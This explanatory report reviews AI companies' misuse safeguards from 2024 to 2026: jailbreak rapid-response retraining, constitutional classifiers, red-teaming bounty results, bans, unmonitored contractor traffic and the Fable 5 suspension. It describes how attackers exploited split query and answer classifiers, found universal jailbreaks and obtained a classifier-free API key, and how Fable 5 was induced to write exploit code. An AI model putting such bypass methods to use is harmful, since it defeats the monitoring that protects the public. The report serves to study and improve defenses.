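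Greenblatt put the chance of takeover at roughly 30% and expected perhaps 20% of people to die from takeover and other AI-related causes. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open releases killed 100,000 people, it would still save more lives than that if it reduced the expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000. The argument is hard to check because nobody can measure such a small effect. Open releases could even increase the expected deaths, because they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thought was probably bad. He did not try to justify the size of the benefit in full.

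One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, companies could keep the largest models closed and still provide most of the benefit. Greenblatt wrote that the benefits of releasing weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access would allow much of the same research without giving bioterrorists the weights.

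In January 2024 Greenblatt hoped to keep dangerous models closed. By June 2025 he would not campaign for their release, but he thought people mainly concerned about AI takeover should not campaign against it, partly because open models are popular and the fight would hurt them politically. He wanted companies that release open models to test them properly, remove virology from the training data and push for better screening of DNA orders. He expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

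The 100,000 figure also depends on his earlier proposal. Greenblatt believed companies could mostly mitigate the risk if they kept the weights closed. If their safeguards fail, attackers can already get help from closed models, so an open release causes fewer additional deaths. He thought it plausible that several closed models of mid-2025 were already above the danger threshold without the safeguards that crossing it should trigger, and put the chance at about 35% for OpenAI's o3. One reader responded that giving up open models might not be worthwhile if closed ones were not significantly safer.

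His estimate was much lower for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths in expectation. He said the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer or if other developers were always at least as safe. He thought there was only a 25% chance that the model met OpenAI's threshold for high risk. OpenAI had filtered the training data, but Greenblatt saw no substantial drop in the model's scores on any biology task, even in virology. He tentatively supported the release and said that Redwood would probably find the model useful for its own research.

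### How long closed models stay ahead

The gap between closed and open models limits how long a company's safeguards can keep a new capability away from attackers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as an open one on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models.

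Other measures give a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the longer gap may be more accurate.

Claude Opus 4 is now about 18 months old, so open-weight models have passed it in general capability by any of these measures. They may still be weaker in biology if their developers filtered the relevant data out of training. Unless that filtering works and nobody reverses it, the situation Greenblatt described in June 2025 has probably arrived.

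Anthropic argued in July 2026 that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because developers have little ability to guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them after release. It worried that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus, while building defences would take years. It still opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Instead, it wanted mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such a rule would also reduce the advantage of the lax competitor that the biology student might choose, but Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would have to apply worldwide, including in China.

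## What AI companies built and what tests found, 2024 to 2026

One of Greenblatt's optional measures was to collect new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers on them. In November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Rapid Response*, a test of much the same idea. They assumed that a company can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it, perhaps because a person has to review it. Greenblatt's plan involves the same delay. Peng and colleagues thank Shlegeris for feedback on the project's direction.

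Researchers started with one successful example of each of six known types of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each type, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that screens queries. This cut successful attacks more than 240-fold for the same types and more than 15-fold for variants the classifier had not seen. The classifier refused hardly any more harmless queries than before. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. With training on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers added the imitations.

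The company still has to notice the first example. Peng and colleagues thought this would be easier if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to attackers'. They also warned that attackers who knew about the retraining might design attacks to evade it. The method suits harms that require sustained use of a jailbroken model, because the company can fix the weakness before much damage accumulates. It may be inadequate if a single answer can do great harm. Greenblatt's monitoring also depends on the harm requiring sustained use.

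### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic adopted this kind of retraining when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes safeguards covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, attack methods that work on most dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic assumed that an attacker without expert training would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, whereas Greenblatt had assumed hundreds. If an attacker needs only 30, the monitor has to flag about 16% of dangerous queries, instead of 5%, to keep Greenblatt's 99.4% chance of catching the attacker.

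This table compares the two designs:

| Greenblatt, January 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| A main model without biology and a separate biology model | One model, biology included |
| A passport check for every biology user | Manual vetting of customers who need access without the real-time classifiers |
| Varied classifiers that flag queries but let the answers through | Classifiers that block dangerous queries and answers in real time |
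| Expert review of the most suspicious queries | Slower, more powerful classifiers that search past traffic for jailbreaks |
| Permanent bans and reports to the FBI | Neither is among the six measures Anthropic lists |
| Automated collection of jailbreaks from forums | Outside firms that watch forums and black markets, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks |
| Retraining on new jailbreaks | Retraining on new jailbreaks, often within 1 to 10 days |

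Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for all kinds of policy violations, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company's case for its biology safeguards does not depend on bans.

Blocking answers protects against someone who needs only a few, a case Greenblatt's monitoring handles badly. But anyone who finds a way past the classifiers can keep using it until Anthropic notices. Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. An attacker could send dozens of queries on such a day, so Anthropic's argument depends on attackers needing help spread over weeks, which Anthropic acknowledged it was unsure about. Bans would help, because the slower classifiers could still identify the user after the answers had gone out.

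Anthropic also tested the retraining on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It trained a classifier on imitations of the older half, and the success rate of prompts in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deployment could take days. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

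When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it said they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks. In August 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, thought that misuse through an API was largely solvable, but that companies disclosed very different amounts about their safeguards.

### What the red-teaming measured

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the real-time classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They thank Greenblatt and Shlegeris for feedback and cite Greenblatt's work on AI control, but do not cite the January 2024 post.

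Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its safety classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten dangerous questions. About 183 people took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version, which the testers did not attack, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

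Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' queries against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% of the queries succeeded against a model without safety training, 14% against a model trained to refuse, and 0.5% when two classifiers guarded that model. These results support Greenblatt's view that refusal training matters much less than monitoring.

In a later public challenge about chemical weapons, Anthropic found that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got through all eight. Those four each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic cautioned that its deployed classifiers were smaller and might be less robust.

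One critic of Anthropic's policy argued that ten hours of jailbreaking is little to a serious attacker. Even 50 hours is not much for a team that expects to spend months on a weapon. Anthropic argues that such a team would also have to find the jailbreak well before people hunting for rewards did, and then use it before Anthropic fixed it. Jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this for two jailbreaks on a difficult science test, where Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between those two results suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that lower the score less.

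Cunningham and colleagues addressed a weakness in the earlier design, which used one classifier to read the query and another to read the answer. Attackers had learned to exploit the fact that neither saw the whole exchange. Greenblatt had suggested giving some classifiers only part of the exchange to make them harder to fool, so these attacks count against relying on such classifiers alone. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the query and answer together, then reduced the computation required by having a small model screen everything first. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier and contributes to the final score.

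They paid people to attack each version. A serious jailbreak here means one that answered more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal one answered all eight:

| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for query and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
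| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Two stages with a probe (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The zero for the third version is misleading, because experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers attacked the final version for about 1,700 hours, making 198,000 attempts, and found one serious jailbreak. The evidence that it is more robust than the third version is weak, because the same number of attempts at the third version's rate would have produced between one and two.

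Two other results favor Greenblatt's plan. The probe and the separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. He had wanted a varied ensemble for this reason. The final version flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic, which is half the share he assumed experts could review for a biology model but five times the share he suggested for a main API. At the earlier estimate of $5 per expert review, reviewing every flag in a billion queries would cost $2.5 million, or a quarter of a cent per query.

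None of these tests examined the effect of bans. Sharma and colleagues counted people as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, and let them revise a report once after seeing which answers had passed. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from people with more than 5% of their queries refused. The people who tested the final version must therefore have received more than 9,900 refusals in total, and they could keep trying. Greenblatt's proposal would have permanently banned each of them after one confirmed attempt.

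The tests therefore measure robustness, and Greenblatt's central claim, that banning users lets a company manage with a weaker monitor, remains untested. The results make the claim more plausible, because someone who has 5% of their queries flagged can expect the first flag at about the twentieth query, while the testers needed 198,000 attempts to find one serious jailbreak. But an attacker might buy a jailbreak that fools every classifier, or develop one on a copy of the system.

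### Separate access for biologists

By 2026 Anthropic had adopted something close to Greenblatt's optional idea of sending suspicious queries to a weaker model. Claude Fable 5, which it released in June, could outperform experts on some highly complex biology tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flags a query, a less capable model answers instead, which in August was Claude Opus 5.

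An update that month reduced these switches by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still does not answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists cannot use it for much of their work. Users can see when the switch happens, whereas Greenblatt wanted flags to be silent.

Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to several of its models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI says its Life Science Research Special Access Program lets vetted institutions use a less restricted version of its services, and it considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. For other users, OpenAI has a two-stage monitor. The first stage checks whether the conversation is about biology.

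Both programmes resemble Greenblatt's separate endpoint with identity checks, although neither company credits him with the idea. OpenAI requires an institution with a service agreement, which is stricter than a passport check. This makes it harder for a lone attacker to get in, but it would also exclude the independent student one of Greenblatt's readers worried about.

### Bans and review in practice

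Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the clearest account of bans. It describes five cases of worrying biological research. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies.

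The case followed the sequence Greenblatt proposed, with a flag, a human review, a ban and a referral. The operator returned within days of the ban, and within weeks was working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. The case suggests that without strong identity checks, bans will not keep out a determined group.

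The second case supports Greenblatt's assumption that serious projects need a lot of help. A researcher working on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers prevented the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for this work, so the researcher used weaker ones, which Anthropic believes provided mainly clerical help. In the third case, someone took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox with Opus 5. This person was one of more than a dozen customers sharing a reseller's account. A monitor that used the account's history would be working from a mixture of unrelated people's messages, and a passport check would identify only the reseller.

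The last two cases, which involved toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons, were the hardest to review. The classifiers let most of the work through because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic eventually banned the users for evading its regional restrictions, but did not claim that any of the scientists in the five cases intended harm. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

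Greenblatt's calculation assumes that experts recognise misuse when they read it. In these cases, the investigators had far more than a single query to go on and still could not settle the question. However, the people under investigation were trained scientists, some of them in state-supported programmes, while Greenblatt had in mind a less expert team, which would probably be easier to recognise. The cases are more relevant to the reader's warning that better models would attract governments.

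### Traffic that nobody monitored

Monitoring also has to cover every route to the model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article about a risk report Anthropic published in August. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of flagged exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often inadequately, and Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got such a job.

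Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses. The search shows that a company can screen a very large volume of text with little human reading. But it took place up to eleven months after the conversations, too late for a ban to have stopped anyone.

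The red-teaming results don't cover this kind of failure, because the testers attacked systems with the classifiers running. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers that block answers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the related model Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could do the same things. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for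 everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

A passport check would have given Anthropic some of the information it lacked, but Greenblatt proposed one only for the biology model. The suspension suggests that a company may need to identify its general users for reasons other than catching attackers.

The dispute also concerned how much robustness a government will demand, since the US government acted on a single narrow jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to use monitoring to shut down the ones that succeeded. To do this, it had started keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it said had real downsides. This approach is close to Greenblatt's position that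 a company can tolerate some successful jailbreaks if it watches its users.

In response, Anthropic made the model more robust by training a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.
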